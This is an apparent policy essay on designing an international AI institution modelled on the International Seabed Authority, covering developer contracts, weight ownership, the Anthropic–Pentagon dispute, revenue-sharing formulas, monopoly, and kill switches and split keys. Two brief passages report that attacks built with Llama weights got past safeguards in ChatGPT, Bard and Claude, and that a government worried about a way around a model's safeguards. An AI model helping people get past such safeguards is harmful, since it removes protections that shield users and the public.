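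The contract also has to specify what happens to a model that the institution rejects as dangerous. Unlike a defective bridge, such a model may still be very valuable. If the developer could keep and sell it, the rejection would protect nobody. The institution should therefore own rejected models as well, and pay the developer enough that it can report a dangerous result without being ruined financially.

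A model may also be more capable than the contract requires. Suppose the institution orders a system to help write software and receives one that can also break into most computer networks. The system meets every requirement, so refusing it would breach an ordinary contract. Before training begins, the parties should agree on a short list of abilities that would suspend acceptance and deployment, and let the institution's testers add to it.

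### Ownership of weights and methods

In the model by Hart and colleagues, the owner of a facility decides everything that the contract doesn't cover. If the developer owned the weights and the data centre, it could cut costs in ways the contract doesn't cover without asking the institution. If the institution owned them, the developer would need its permission for many changes, but would also have less incentive to innovate. The institution can partly offset this with bonuses for improvements.

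To improve the model, the institution needs not only the weights but also the training code, the data and many methods that the developer may have invented earlier at its own expense. The developer won't want to hand these over to an institution that might hire its competitor next. As a reasonable compromise, the developer could keep its older methods but license them to the institution for maintaining and repairing this model. An independent custodian could hold a copy and release it only in circumstances the contract lists.

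The knowledge the developer gains from the project is harder to divide. Its engineers will remember which experiments worked and use that knowledge in their next commercial model, even if they never copy a file. Under the contract, the institution could pay the developer a lower fee to account for this advantage, but neither side could measure it well.

### Permitted uses and the Pentagon dispute

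The contract must also settle what the institution may do with the model. In 2026 a dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department tested who decides this when a developer and a government disagree.

According to Anthropic's court petition, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the US defence department began using the company's model, Claude, in March 2025 under a special policy for government. That September the department insisted on being able to use the model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all its restrictions except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In March 2026 the department designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws, which barred defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

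Courts have ruled differently on the two designations. In August a federal judge in California struck one down, ruling that the department had violated Anthropic's right to free speech. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority found the department reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to prevent uses the department considered authorised. The judges in the majority accepted that the company might have noble intentions, but ruled that those intentions made no legal difference.

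The dissenting judge thought the law didn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (ABC News, 2026). Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree to rehear it.

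So far, neither side has been able to impose its terms. Anthropic kept its two restrictions but lost the department's business, and the department could remove Claude from its systems but didn't get a version without the restrictions. The judges were deciding whether the government could lawfully exclude the company, so their rulings don't settle who should control a model's uses under an ordinary contract.

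An international institution would have less leverage over a developer than the Pentagon does, because it couldn't bar thousands of other contractors from using the developer's products in their work for the institution. A phrase like "all lawful uses" would mean little if the institution's members had different laws on surveillance or autonomous weapons. The contract should list forbidden uses and name a body to decide cases the list doesn't cover. It should require the developer to disclose every restriction trained into the model, and prohibit either side from changing these restrictions without the other's consent after the institution accepts the model.

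If the institution owned the weights, it could hire someone else to remove restrictions that the developer insisted on. This would stop a private company from overruling the governments that paid for the model. It would also remove a safeguard if those governments wanted to use the model against their own citizens. Requiring a supermajority vote to weaken a restriction would preserve some of that protection.

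### Security and replacing the developer

The contract has to specify security precautions, such as limits on who can reach the model's weights, and let the institution test them with simulated break-ins. Requiring only that nobody steal the weights isn't enough, because a thief who copies them leaves the originals in place and the institution may never find out. The same duties must bind subcontractors, since Urenco's centrifuge designs leaked through one.

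Security is also an obvious place for a developer to save money, because weak security looks much like strong security until someone breaks in. Large penalties help only up to a point, because a developer can't pay more than it owns and a stolen model could cause much more damage than that. The institution should therefore pay for security separately, at cost, so that the developer gains nothing by cutting it.

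The institution also needs a way to take over the work if the developer goes bankrupt, performs badly or refuses to continue. Hart and colleagues point out that a government can dismiss a general it suspects of treason, but might have to wait until a private army breaks its contract, which could be too late. The American government often deals with a milder version of this problem by reserving the right in its contracts to end the work whenever it chooses, in return for compensation, and an AI institution should have the same right.

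The right to replace the developer would be difficult to exercise in practice. The institution would need current copies of the weights, code and data, a lease on the data centre that didn't end with the developer's contract, and people who could run the system. Since it couldn't force the developer's engineers to stay, it could pay a second developer to keep a small team familiar with the system and to rehearse a takeover once a year. This would be expensive, but without it the threat to replace the developer wouldn't be very credible.

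### Contractors' influence on the institution

Even a well-written contract may protect the public poorly if the developer can influence the people who enforce it. The International Seabed Authority has this problem because it both writes the rules for mining companies and signs contracts with them. *Navigating private-sector contractor participation at the International Seabed Authority* (2026), from the Norwegian anti-corruption research centre U4, examines these companies' attempts to gain a formal place at the Authority's meetings.

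In 2024, two mining contractors from Nauru and Tonga formed an association and applied for it to join the Authority's meetings as a non-governmental observer, a status held mainly by environmental groups, universities and similar bodies. Both contractors belong to the Canadian firm The Metals Company. Vanuatu objected, and the Assembly's president rejected the application. But a consultancy that worked for The Metals Company was admitted the same year without discussion. The association applied again in 2025, with a third contractor as a member. Nauru and Tonga supported it, while Chile, Costa Rica and Panama objected. The Assembly postponed the decision until July 2026.

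U4 found that private contractors already have about as much access as observers, and sometimes more. They can attend as members of their sponsoring states' delegations, and in 2025 some sat in closed negotiations that excluded observers. Contractors also have an annual meeting with the Authority's staff and can challenge its decisions before an international tribunal. They supply most of the scientific data on their sites and much of the information for the Authority's financial models.

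Its researchers attend the meetings as members of observer delegations, so they have an interest in how the Authority treats observers. They also rely partly on their own notes, because the Authority doesn't publish full records. But much of the contractors' access is visible in published rules and delegate lists.

U4 recommends giving contractors a separate observer category or other open ways to give their views. If they get their own category, private contractors should no longer sit in state delegations, where their role is easy to miss. The Authority could exclude them from discussions in which they have a direct conflict of interest, such as one about a lawsuit they have brought. U4 also recommends rules on lobbying and conflicts of interest, and a waiting period before officials can join companies or company staff can become officials.

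Its preferred model is the World Health Organization's policy on outside groups. The WHO checks who funds and governs a group, and treats an association that represents companies as part of the private sector even if the association makes no profit. It keeps a public register of its dealings with such groups and excludes commercial interests from writing health standards. U4 warns that simply shutting contractors out could push them towards less visible forms of influence.

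Separating contractors from governments is harder when a government owns the contractor. U4's *Managing conflicts of interest at the International Seabed Authority* reports that in 2022 the president of the Authority's Council also headed an organisation with an exploration contract. In 2025, nine countries had seats on all the Authority's main decision-making and advisory bodies while holding or sponsoring contracts that those bodies regulated. An AI institution whose members owned shares in its developer would have a similar problem. It should at least bar those members from voting on whether the developer had met its obligations.

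A developer would also have more influence over an AI institution than a mining company has over the Authority, because the developer would know far more about the product than anyone else. Many of the people qualified to test frontier models have worked for one of the few companies that make them, or might want to. A two-year ban on moving between the institution and its contractor would reduce the temptation to please a future employer but make recruitment harder. The institution would probably have to pay its testers close to what the developers pay.

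## Dividing the returns among countries

Once a contractor delivers a working model, the countries behind the project have to decide who benefits from it. A treaty could promise each country a share of the profit, cheap access to the models, technical knowledge, a say in decisions, or a combination of these.

A government can spend its share of the profit on anything, but only once there is a profit. Cheap access to the models can help sooner, though mainly in countries with the infrastructure and skills to use them. Technical knowledge could eventually let a country test, adapt or build models itself, but it is also the hardest benefit to take back and the most likely to help someone copy the technology. A say in decisions lets a country object to them before they affect it.

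MacAskill's draft treaty for Forethought would give countries outside the project but "in good standing" a fraction of the profits and let them buy access to the models that the project chose to open up. Members would also have influence over decisions and the right to buy frontier chips, but technical knowledge is not among the benefits listed for either group.

A say in an institution is worth less to a country that can't afford to attend its meetings. The International Seabed Authority's *Report of the Finance Committee* (2026) records that a voluntary fund helping members from developing countries attend two of the Authority's expert committees was $115,418 overdrawn in June 2026.

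### Paying by investment, country, population or need

Paying countries in proportion to their investment rewards those that took the risk, but gives nothing to those that couldn't afford to invest. MacAskill would divide most of the profit this way. Under the earlier assumptions about a $1 trillion project, 1% of the shares would cost about $11 billion and would earn $1 billion in a year when the project distributed $100 billion.

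The exception is the 10% reserved for countries in good standing. Half of the income from this reserve would be divided equally among those countries, and half according to population. If the project distributed $100 billion, and 190 countries with a combined 8.2 billion people were in good standing, the reserve would receive $10 billion. Each country would get about $26 million from the equal half, plus about 61 cents per person from the other half.

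Nigeria, with about 240 million people, would receive $26 million plus $146 million, or roughly $173 million, which is 72 cents per person. Singapore, with about 6 million people, would receive $30 million, or $5 per person, although Singaporeans are far richer. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, would receive $2,600 per person.

Paying countries according to need would give more to poorer ones. The table shows how four rules would divide the whole $10 billion between poorer countries and all others.

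| Rule | Nigeria | Per Nigerian | Singapore | Per Singaporean |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Equal per country | $53 million | $0.22 | $53 million | $8.77 |
| By population | $293 million | $1.22 | $7 million | $1.22 |
| MacAskill's half and half | $173 million | $0.72 | $30 million | $5.00 |
| By need | $366 million | $1.52 | $1.2 million | $0.19 |

The last row borrows a formula for sharing seabed revenue. The percentages for the two countries, based on population and income data from 2015–2019, come from *A Framework for the Common Heritage Fund*, a report by the consultant Cooper for the International Seabed Authority.

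These calculations assume that members of the project also share in the reserve. MacAskill doesn't say so directly, but it is the natural reading of his draft, which promises members everything that outsiders in good standing receive. If the nine founders were excluded, the payments would rise slightly, to about $28 million per country and 67 cents per person.

The reserve is also meant to give countries a reason not to steal the project's model weights or race against it. The money alone would be a weak reason, since China would receive about $0.9 billion, probably much less than it would cost to train a competitive model. Losing access to the project's models and to trade in AI products would be a stronger deterrent.

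A country would lose good standing if it tried to train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP without the project's permission, or if it attacked a member, including by hacking. The members would decide by a supermajority whether a country had done either. MacAskill doesn't specify who would get an excluded country's share. If it went back to the investors, they would profit from excluding countries, so it would be better to divide it among the other countries in good standing.

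### Seabed royalties

The Finance Committee of the International Seabed Authority has been working since 2018 on how to share revenue from deep-sea mining. Most of this money would come from royalties on the value of what miners produce, and contractors would also pay annual fees. Cooper assumes a royalty rate of 2.5% for the first five years of production and 7.5% afterwards, although he uses 7.0% in one estimate.

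According to Cooper, MIT researchers estimated in 2023 that each mine would bring the Authority an average of $90 million to $105 million a year. The Authority would first pay its running costs, currently about $13.5 million a year, and then set money aside for developing countries whose mines on land lost business to seabed mining. Nobody knows how much those countries would need, but one study Cooper cites uses 25% of mining revenue as an illustration. On revenue of $100 million, these two deductions would leave $61.5 million for the Authority's roughly 170 members, or about $360,000 each if they shared it equally.

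Countries probably won't share the returns equally. A 2022 study for the International Seabed Authority compared three formulas for sharing revenue. Each starts from population and then shifts money towards poorer countries. The Authority's Finance Committee called one of them, the geometric mean formula, "a useful starting point for conversation".

Cooper describes this formula as the geometric mean (the square root of the product) of a country's share of population and its share of inverse income per person. However, apart from those at the minimum or maximum, the payments he lists are almost exactly proportional to *P*/*Y* rather than to its square root, where *P* is population and *Y* is income per person.

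Comparing Bangladesh and Germany shows how much the square root matters. Bangladesh has 1.9 times as many people as Germany, and Germany's income per person is 29.5 times as high as Bangladesh's, so *P*/*Y* is about 57 times as large for Bangladesh. Out of $250 million, Cooper's table gives Bangladesh $11.3 million and Germany $198,000, which matches that ratio. With a square root, Bangladesh would receive only about 7.6 times as much as Germany. Governments should settle whether the formula includes the square root before they agree to it.

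The formula also sets minimum and maximum shares. India would receive the maximum of 16.31%, or $40.8 million. Without that limit, it would get more than a quarter of the money. Singapore, Belize and Fiji would all receive the minimum, $28,788, although income per person in Singapore is more than 12 times that in Belize. The formula therefore favours large poor countries but does little for small ones. A 2025 update added a measure of vulnerability to economic and environmental shocks, which might help small islands.

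So far there has been no commercial revenue to share. A&O Shearman's *Deep Sea Mining In 2026* (2026) reports that the Authority's Council approved no mining in March 2026, and blue News' *Deep-sea mining* (2026) reports that the summer session also ended without agreed mining rules. Hutchins's *Deep sea mining* (2026) lists benefit sharing among the unfinished parts of those rules.

The Metals Company has meanwhile applied to mine under American law. Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reported in November that the company expected an answer by mid-December. Cooper calculates that the company's leading site could earn the Authority $240 million to $285 million a year at full production. The Authority would probably receive nothing if the company mined outside its system.

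### Payments to governments, or a fund

In July 2025 the Authority's Assembly asked its staff to develop the idea of a Common Heritage Fund, which could replace or supplement payments to governments. Cooper's design has two separate budgets for grants, called "windows".

Through the first window, each country could apply with a suitable proposal, for example for ocean research or scientific training, and receive money up to a limit set by the sharing formula. A fifth of the budget would top up funding for unusually promising projects. The second window would pay for regional and national training and research centres. The Authority has two so far, in China and Egypt.

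Gu (2026), in *The ISA's approach to equitable benefit sharing*, warns that a fund would give the International Seabed Authority more control over the money and could leave less for the countries and peoples that the treaty was meant to help. The Authority might also be departing from the kind of fairness that the treaty's drafters intended. Gu acknowledges that a fund would reduce the risk that governments would misuse the money, for instance by spending it on a war.

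Cooper argues that most countries would receive too little cash for it to matter, whereas pooled money could achieve something. He also says that money from minerals that can't be replaced should go into lasting investments, such as knowledge and skills, so that later generations benefit too.

The point about small sums is convincing for research centres, but much less so for the first window, which divides the money by country again. If $61.5 million were distributed under the 2022 formula, the smallest limits would be about $7,000, less than half of the $15,000 Cooper would offer a country to help it prepare an application. Small countries would do better with a regional project or with the cash.

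The fund is still a concept. Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026) reports that observer organisations cautioned against Cooper's approach at the Assembly in July 2026. Greenpeace International (2026), which campaigns against deep-sea mining, argues that the current proposals would leave governments in the global South with "mere token payments" while they bore the risks. On Cooper's figures, "token" fairly describes what most small countries would get.

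An AI treaty should specify whether governments have a right to cash, because the Law of the Sea Convention's wording on this is disputed. Under the Convention, coastal states must pay a percentage of what they extract from the continental shelf more than 200 nautical miles from shore, starting at 1% in the sixth year of production and reaching 7% in the twelfth. The payments must go through the Authority, "which shall distribute them to States Parties". Cooper thinks a fund could satisfy this wording, but some members of the Finance Committee disagree.

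### The Windfall Clause

Countries could also share in AI profits without owning any part of a developer. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed that AI companies sign a binding promise to give away part of any extremely large profits, defined as those above a certain fraction of world output. In the paper's example, a company would give nothing from profits below 0.1% of world output, 1% of the part between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of the part between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that.

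Suppose world output is $120 trillion. A company with a profit of $100 billion would owe nothing, because the first threshold is $120 billion. A company with a profit of $2 trillion would owe 1% of the $1.08 trillion between the first two thresholds and 20% of the remaining $800 billion. That comes to about $171 billion, or $21 for every person in the world. MacAskill's reserve would pay $10 billion in the first case and $200 billion in the second.

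A company that thinks such profits are unlikely gives up little by signing, and might gain goodwill or recruit more easily. If the profits arrive, it will have a strong reason to avoid keeping its promise, perhaps by moving the money to a related company. By then, it might also be powerful enough to resist a court.

No major developer is publicly known to have signed a windfall clause. In 2019 OpenAI adopted a related arrangement, which capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and assigned anything above that to its non-profit parent, but it dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025. A promise to an outside body that could sue would be harder to drop, so an institution that paid for a training run could make a windfall clause a condition of the contract.

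The clause raises the most money if one company earns most of the money. If ten companies each made $200 billion instead of one making $2 trillion, each would owe 1% of $80 billion. Together they would pay $8 billion instead of $171 billion.

### When competition passes the gains to users

Competition can also reduce the total profit. Suppose a model does a job that is worth $100 to a customer and costs $10 to do. A developer without competitors might charge $60, so it would earn $50 and the customer would gain $40. If several developers had equally good models, the price might fall to $11. The developer that did the job would then earn $1 and the customer would gain $89. Someone with a right to 10% of the profit would get $5 in the first case and 10 cents in the second.

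Customers do much better in the second case, but a country where few people use AI gets little from either the profit or the low price.

MacAskill's project would have a monopoly, so it could make large profits, but the money would come from its customers, including those in poor countries. If Nigerians spent $1 billion a year on the project's models and $500 million of that was profit, their government would get back about $173 million. Halving the price for Nigerians would save them $500 million on the same use, and the project would still cover its costs. Intelsat couldn't offer a discount like this because its rules required it to charge every country the same rate.

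An institution that expected strong competition could ask for a royalty on sales, as the seabed authority plans to do. At a price of $11 and a profit of $1, a 5% royalty would bring in 55 cents, while a 5% share of the profit would bring in 5 cents. But the royalty would take more than half of the developer's profit, so developers would probably raise their prices to pass most of it on to users.

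## Outside developers, withdrawal and control of the assets

The profit an AI institution can share depends partly on who else may build frontier AI. A treaty could forbid its members to develop it outside the institution, or let the institution compete with private companies. Either way, a powerful state might refuse to join, and the country that hosts the data centres might take them over.

### Monopoly or competition

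The main argument for a monopoly is that competitors make each other rush. Suppose a developer thinks its model has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe if released now, and 2% if released after another year of safety work. It thinks a rival's model would have a 15% chance. Suppose also that only the first release matters, and that waiting would give the rival an even chance of releasing first. The developer then puts the risk of waiting at 8.5% (half of 2% plus half of 15%). This is higher than 5%, so it releases now. Without the rival, it would have waited and faced a 2% risk.

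*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls this reasoning "benevolent preemption" and attributes it to the leaders of major AI laboratories. The founders of a public institution could easily reason the same way, since they would presumably trust their own safety rules more than a company's. If the institution only added one more competitor, it might make the race more dangerous.

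MacAskill's plan for Forethought would stop most of the competition. He thinks even being able to pause for a few months at a time could be hugely valuable, and that a monopoly could ban especially dangerous uses and protect its weights more easily. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) adds that a small number of developers is easier to monitor. It also warns that pressure to make a profit can push companies away from their safety goals, so a monopoly helps only if the developer is responsible. A public institution would face less of this pressure, but members who had invested a trillion dollars would still want their money back.

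MacAskill lists concentrated power, less innovation and slow or incompetent management as drawbacks of a monopoly. He leans toward an international project over well-regulated private development, but isn't confident. Outsiders would also find it harder to check a monopoly's model for hidden flaws, because they would have no independently built model of similar strength to compare it with.

MacAskill's monopoly would cover only training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP. At the rates estimated earlier, EFAI would need about seven years to reach that figure with its planned computing capacity, and Stargate about six days with its planned ten gigawatts. Members could exceed the limit if the project approved and could verify that the new model wouldn't meaningfully automate AI research. The project could also change the limit. The draft treaty doesn't list this as a major decision, so the United States could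 apparently decide alone which of its allies' laboratories needed permission.

### Competing with unrestricted products

Without a monopoly, the institution would have to compete for customers with less scrupulous companies. Gans (2025), an economist, built a theoretical model of this problem in *Can Socially Minded Governance Control the Artificial General Intelligence Beast?*, published in *Management Science*. He favoured the well-meaning side by assuming that the risks of AGI are real, that safe AGI products are possible, and that some funders will pay for them even if this doesn't maximise profits. In the model, these funders set up a socially minded developer, while for-profit firms can release unrestricted products that may cause harm.

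Gans concludes that the socially minded developer can't minimise this harm. Once both kinds of product are on sale, it can reduce the use of unrestricted ones only by competing with them, which is prohibitively expensive. It therefore doesn't pre-empt the for-profit firms' AGI either.

An invented example shows where such a cost could come from. Suppose an unrestricted product is worth $100 a month to a customer, a safe one is worth $80, and each costs $10 a month to run. The for-profit firm can cut the price of its unrestricted product to $10 without making a loss, which leaves the customer $90 a month better off. To match that, the safe developer would have to give its product away and pay the customer $10 a month. It would lose $20 a month on each customer, or $120 billion a year on 500 million customers. A firm that expected the safe developer to run out of money or give up would develop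 its product anyway.

The loss per customer equals the difference in value between the products, so the safe developer could compete at a much lower cost if its safety restrictions made the product only slightly worse. But some customers want what the restrictions prevent. A criminal who needs help breaking into networks won't use a model that refuses, even if it is free.

Gans's working paper, *Can Socially-Minded Governance Control the AGI Beast?*, reached a stronger conclusion, that the socially minded developer had neither the incentive nor the ability to limit unrestricted products. The published version emphasizes cost, which leaves a small chance that governments could succeed, because they can spend more than charities. Even so, a subsidy of $120 billion a year would be hard to defend to taxpayers.

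If a legal ban stopped for-profit firms from releasing unrestricted products, the institution wouldn't have to undercut them. But a government that could enforce such a ban could also require private companies to sell only safe products, so it might not need to own a developer. The case for public ownership would then depend on other benefits, such as sharing the profits or being able to pause development. The ban also wouldn't apply in any country that refused to adopt it.

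### An Airbus for AI

A competing public laboratory makes more sense if its purpose is to make its members independent. Public AI's *An Airbus for AI* (2025) announced a proposal by Joshua Tan, Brandon Jackson, Robin Berjon and Diane Coyle for an international frontier laboratory with public and private partners and open infrastructure. The proposal is aimed at places such as Europe, Canada, Japan, Australia, Singapore and South Korea, which are spending billions on separate national plans without becoming important at the frontier.

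The announcement names no government that has agreed to join and gives no budget. In September 2025 the team was "actively incubating" the idea and helping partners design the first steps. EFAI has a similar aim and is further along, with named members and announced funding.

Gans's result is less of a problem for such a laboratory, which could be useful to its members without driving anyone else's product off the market. But an open public laboratory could make other developers' models less safe. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* notes that programmers used the published weights of Meta's Llama to create attacks that also got past the restrictions in ChatGPT, Bard and Claude.

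### When a powerful state stays outside

The International Seabed Authority claims the sole right to license mining in the international seabed, but the United States never joined it and can license its own miners under a 1980 law. The US government regards such mining as a freedom of the high seas.

In March 2025 The Metals Company, the parent of the Authority's contractors from Nauru and Tonga, announced that its American subsidiary would apply under that law. In April President Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to speed up seabed permits. The Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) reports that in January 2026 NOAA, the responsible American agency, began letting companies apply for exploration and mining together, and that The Metals Company did so the next day. The company also increased the area it wanted from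 about 25,000 to 65,000 square kilometres. Part of the new area overlaps with its subsidiaries' contracts from the Authority. Three other companies have applied for American exploration licences.

The Metals Company still had no permit in early December 2026. According to the company's *TMC Provides Third Quarter 2026 Corporate Update* (2026), the decision it expects by mid-December covers only certification. Certification would mean that NOAA considers the company financially and technically capable and its plan lawful. Canadian Mining Journal's *TMC scores regulatory win in race to mine Pacific seafloor* explains that NOAA must then publish a draft environmental study, take comments and finish the study before deciding on the permit. The company once expected this process to end by the end of March 2027, but now expects the permit before it tests its equipment at sea in the last quarter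 of that year.

Investing News Network's *NOAA Approves TMC's Second Deep-Sea Mining License* (2026) reports that NOAA has already certified the company's separate application to explore another 122,000 square kilometres. Despite the headline, NOAA has not issued the licence. Conservation groups sued in September, arguing that NOAA failed to publish the relevant documents, according to Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026).

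The Authority argues that mining without its approval violates international law, even for states that never joined, and that its members must not recognise anyone's rights to the minerals. *A Commentary on the International Seabed Authority’s (ISA) FAQs for the media* supports the Authority but treats it as less certain that non-members have such a duty, especially if they have always rejected the rule. It also finds almost no way to bring the United States before an international court without American consent.

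The Authority has more power over its own contractors, but it has used that power cautiously. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *2nd Part of the 31st Annual Session of the International Seabed Authority* (2026) describes an inquiry into whether contractors have broken their obligations. The Nauru and Tonga subsidiaries challenged the procedure before an international tribunal, which issued provisional orders. The Authority's Council still extended the Nauru subsidiary's exploration contract in July 2026, but several states insisted that the extension didn't prejudge the inquiry. Members also complained that the American applications covered about 80,000 square kilometres of seabed reserved for the Enterprise.

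Greenpeace told the Council that the American application drew on data the Nauru subsidiary had collected under its contract. An AI developer could likewise learn from a public project and then use that knowledge under the protection of a state outside the treaty. Unlike a mining company, it wouldn't need that state to give it a claim to a deposit.

The Authority still has no mining rules, and this delay also encouraged The Metals Company to leave. The Authority's members disagree about whether mining should start, and 46 countries want a moratorium or precautionary pause. If an AI institution paused development for safety reasons, developers would have a similar incentive to move. Members could threaten to boycott a developer that left, just as the Authority's members are supposed to reject unauthorised minerals. But The Metals Company plans to process its minerals in the United States,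 so it may not need their approval. A boycott of an AI developer would also be weak if the developer moved to a country with a large market.

### Shared keys, switches and data centres

Members would also have to prevent each other from seizing the project's assets. MacAskill's plan relies on scattered data centres, shared kill switches and divided model weights. Decrypting the weights would require six of the nine founders to agree.

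In practice, it would be easier to divide the short key that decrypts the weights, which cryptographers have long known how to do. For example, if the key is 7 and any two members should be able to recover it together, the project could take the line *y* = 7 + 3*x* and give each member a different point on it, such as (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Any two members can draw the line through their points and see that it crosses the vertical axis at 7. A single member can't work out the key, because a line through one point can cross the axis anywhere. To require six members, the project would use a curve that takes six points to determine, and a form of arithmetic in which five points reveal nothing about the key.

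Ordinary chips need decrypted weights to run the model, so once six founders agree to use it, a readable copy exists in somebody's data centre. Some chips protect data while processing it, which makes copying harder, but a host government with physical control of the machines could spend months trying to bypass that protection. Other methods keep data encrypted throughout a calculation, but they are still far too slow for frontier models.

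A kill switch has to be hard to trigger by mistake and hard for the host to block. MacAskill doesn't specify whether one founder could use it alone. If each of the nine founding governments could, and each had an independent 2% chance a year of triggering it by accident or after a break-in, the project would have about a 17% chance of a false shutdown every year. Requiring six governments to agree would almost eliminate that risk, but if the United States persuaded three allies to refuse, the other five founders couldn't shut down the data centres.

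A host could also cut the connection before a shutdown command arrived. Bostrom's suggested arrangement, in which data centres stop unless foreign governments keep sending signals, would solve this problem, but the host might still replace the equipment that checks for the signals.

Spreading the computing power across countries limits what a host gains by seizing the share on its territory. If the United States took over its half of the project's data centres, a 100-day training run would take about 200 days. But the United States could use a finished model almost immediately, because running a model takes much less computing power than training one. Keeping only part of the model in each country would prevent this, but then any host could stop the whole system.

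Dividing keys, operating data centres in several countries and switching them off remotely are all proven techniques. No group of governments is known to have combined them to control a frontier model, and nobody has publicly shown that they would withstand a host determined to defeat them. MacAskill proposes dividing the weights only "if technically feasible", and his draft treaty leaves out the divided weights and the kill switches.

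### What a host can do by law

On 12 June 2026 the American government cut foreigners off from two frontier models without entering a data centre, by sending an order to the company that ran them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says it was told to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most powerful models, for all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and its own foreign employees. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reports that the order also covered citizens of allied countries. Anthropic couldn't easily separate users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

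The government didn't publish the order. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), its most likely basis is a 2018 export control law that lets officials tell a company privately that it needs a licence. Officials had often done this for chip sales to China, but never so broadly. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way around Fable's safeguards, and replied that the weakness was minor and that other public models could find the same software flaws. The company agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but said they should do so through a transparent process set out in law.

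The US government lifted its export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 on 30 June, after the company agreed to several security commitments (The Next Web, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). The government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

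The interruption was short and may have been prompted by a real security concern. But a similar order against an international project could shut out its foreign engineers and inspectors within hours. Kill switches and divided keys wouldn't help, because they let members stop a model but not force the host to let them use it.

A copy abroad might still be subject to American law. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter that ended the restrictions. The letter lifted the licence requirement for exports, for "reexport" (sending the technology from one foreign country to another) and for transfers within a country.

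A treaty could require the host to license all members' access in advance, and to suspend it only after a vote. The project should also keep a working copy in another founding country, and people there who can run it. American law might still prohibit using the copy, but the United States would need that country's help to enforce the prohibition. None of this would stop American soldiers from occupying the data centres in the United States. The other founders could then respond only with what they still controlled, above all the supply of chips and chipmaking equipment.

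### What a departing member keeps

MacAskill's draft treaty has no withdrawal clause. Under the general law of treaties, a member could leave only if all the others agreed, or if it could show that the parties had meant to allow withdrawal or that the nature of the treaty implied a right to withdraw. In practice, the other members would struggle to stop a government from leaving, so the treaty should specify which assets a departing member could take.

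Suppose a founder had paid $21 billion for 1.9% of the project. If it could leave and keep its full dividends, it would profit from other countries' promise not to train frontier models while being free to train its own. Its dividends should therefore depend on whether it still keeps that promise itself. The project could instead buy back the shares, but they would have no market price. Refunding only the original $21 billion would discourage members from leaving once the project became valuable, but it would also penalise a member that left because it thought the project had become dangerous. It would be fairer to have the shares valued independently and pay the member that amount over several years.

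The treaty also has to specify whether a former member can still use the models, to avoid another dispute like Iran's with Eurodif. The natural solution under MacAskill's plan would be to give a former member the same benefits as any other non-member, for as long as it stayed in good standing.

Dividing the keys makes withdrawal harder. When a founder left, the others would need six of the old parts to decrypt the weights, and would then have to encrypt them with a new key and distribute its parts. If the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany left together and withheld their parts, the other five founders couldn't decrypt the stored weights. The four chip-producing countries could use this as a powerful threat, but it would also give the United States a reason to keep a secret unencrypted copy.

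A host country that withdrew would still have the project's buildings and chips on its territory. The treaty could let it buy them at an agreed price after inspectors had checked that no model weights remained on them. The duty of secrecy should continue after withdrawal. The limit on training should also continue, for a period that depends on how soon rivals would catch up anyway.

If the United States withdrew, it could take more with it than any other founder, including half the computing power and probably the contractor and most of the engineers. The other eight founders would have more than enough key parts to decrypt the model, but to use it they would also need an encrypted copy, the code and a contractor willing to work without American approval. They should insist on having these from the beginning. The United States would probably object, because this would make it easier for its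 allies to continue without it.

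## What changes when the thing governed is a technology and not a deposit

Founders that kept a copy of the project's model after an American withdrawal would have one of the world's best systems at first and a fairly ordinary one within a year or so. By contrast, the nodules at the sites reserved for the seabed Enterprise took millions of years to grow and will still be there when the Enterprise is ready to mine them. Many seabed rules depend on facts like this about mineral deposits, so an AI treaty can safely borrow a rule only if the fact it depends on also holds for AI.

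### Six differences between a deposit and a model

| | Seabed deposit | Frontier model | Seabed rule that depends on this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Stays at known coordinates | Runs wherever there are enough chips | A contractor's exclusive right to a mapped area |
| Depletion | Mining uses it up | Use leaves it intact | Royalties on what a miner extracts |
| Copying | Impossible | Cheap and hard to detect | Giving back part of an area |
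| Ageing | The ore lasts indefinitely | Competitors overtake it within months | Reserved areas, with 15 years to use them |
| Knowledge | Samples show roughly what is there before mining | Tests show what it can do only after training | Division into two parts of equal estimated value |
| Harm to outsiders | Mainly to ocean life and to countries that mine the same metals | Possible wherever people use computers | Environmental approval of each site |

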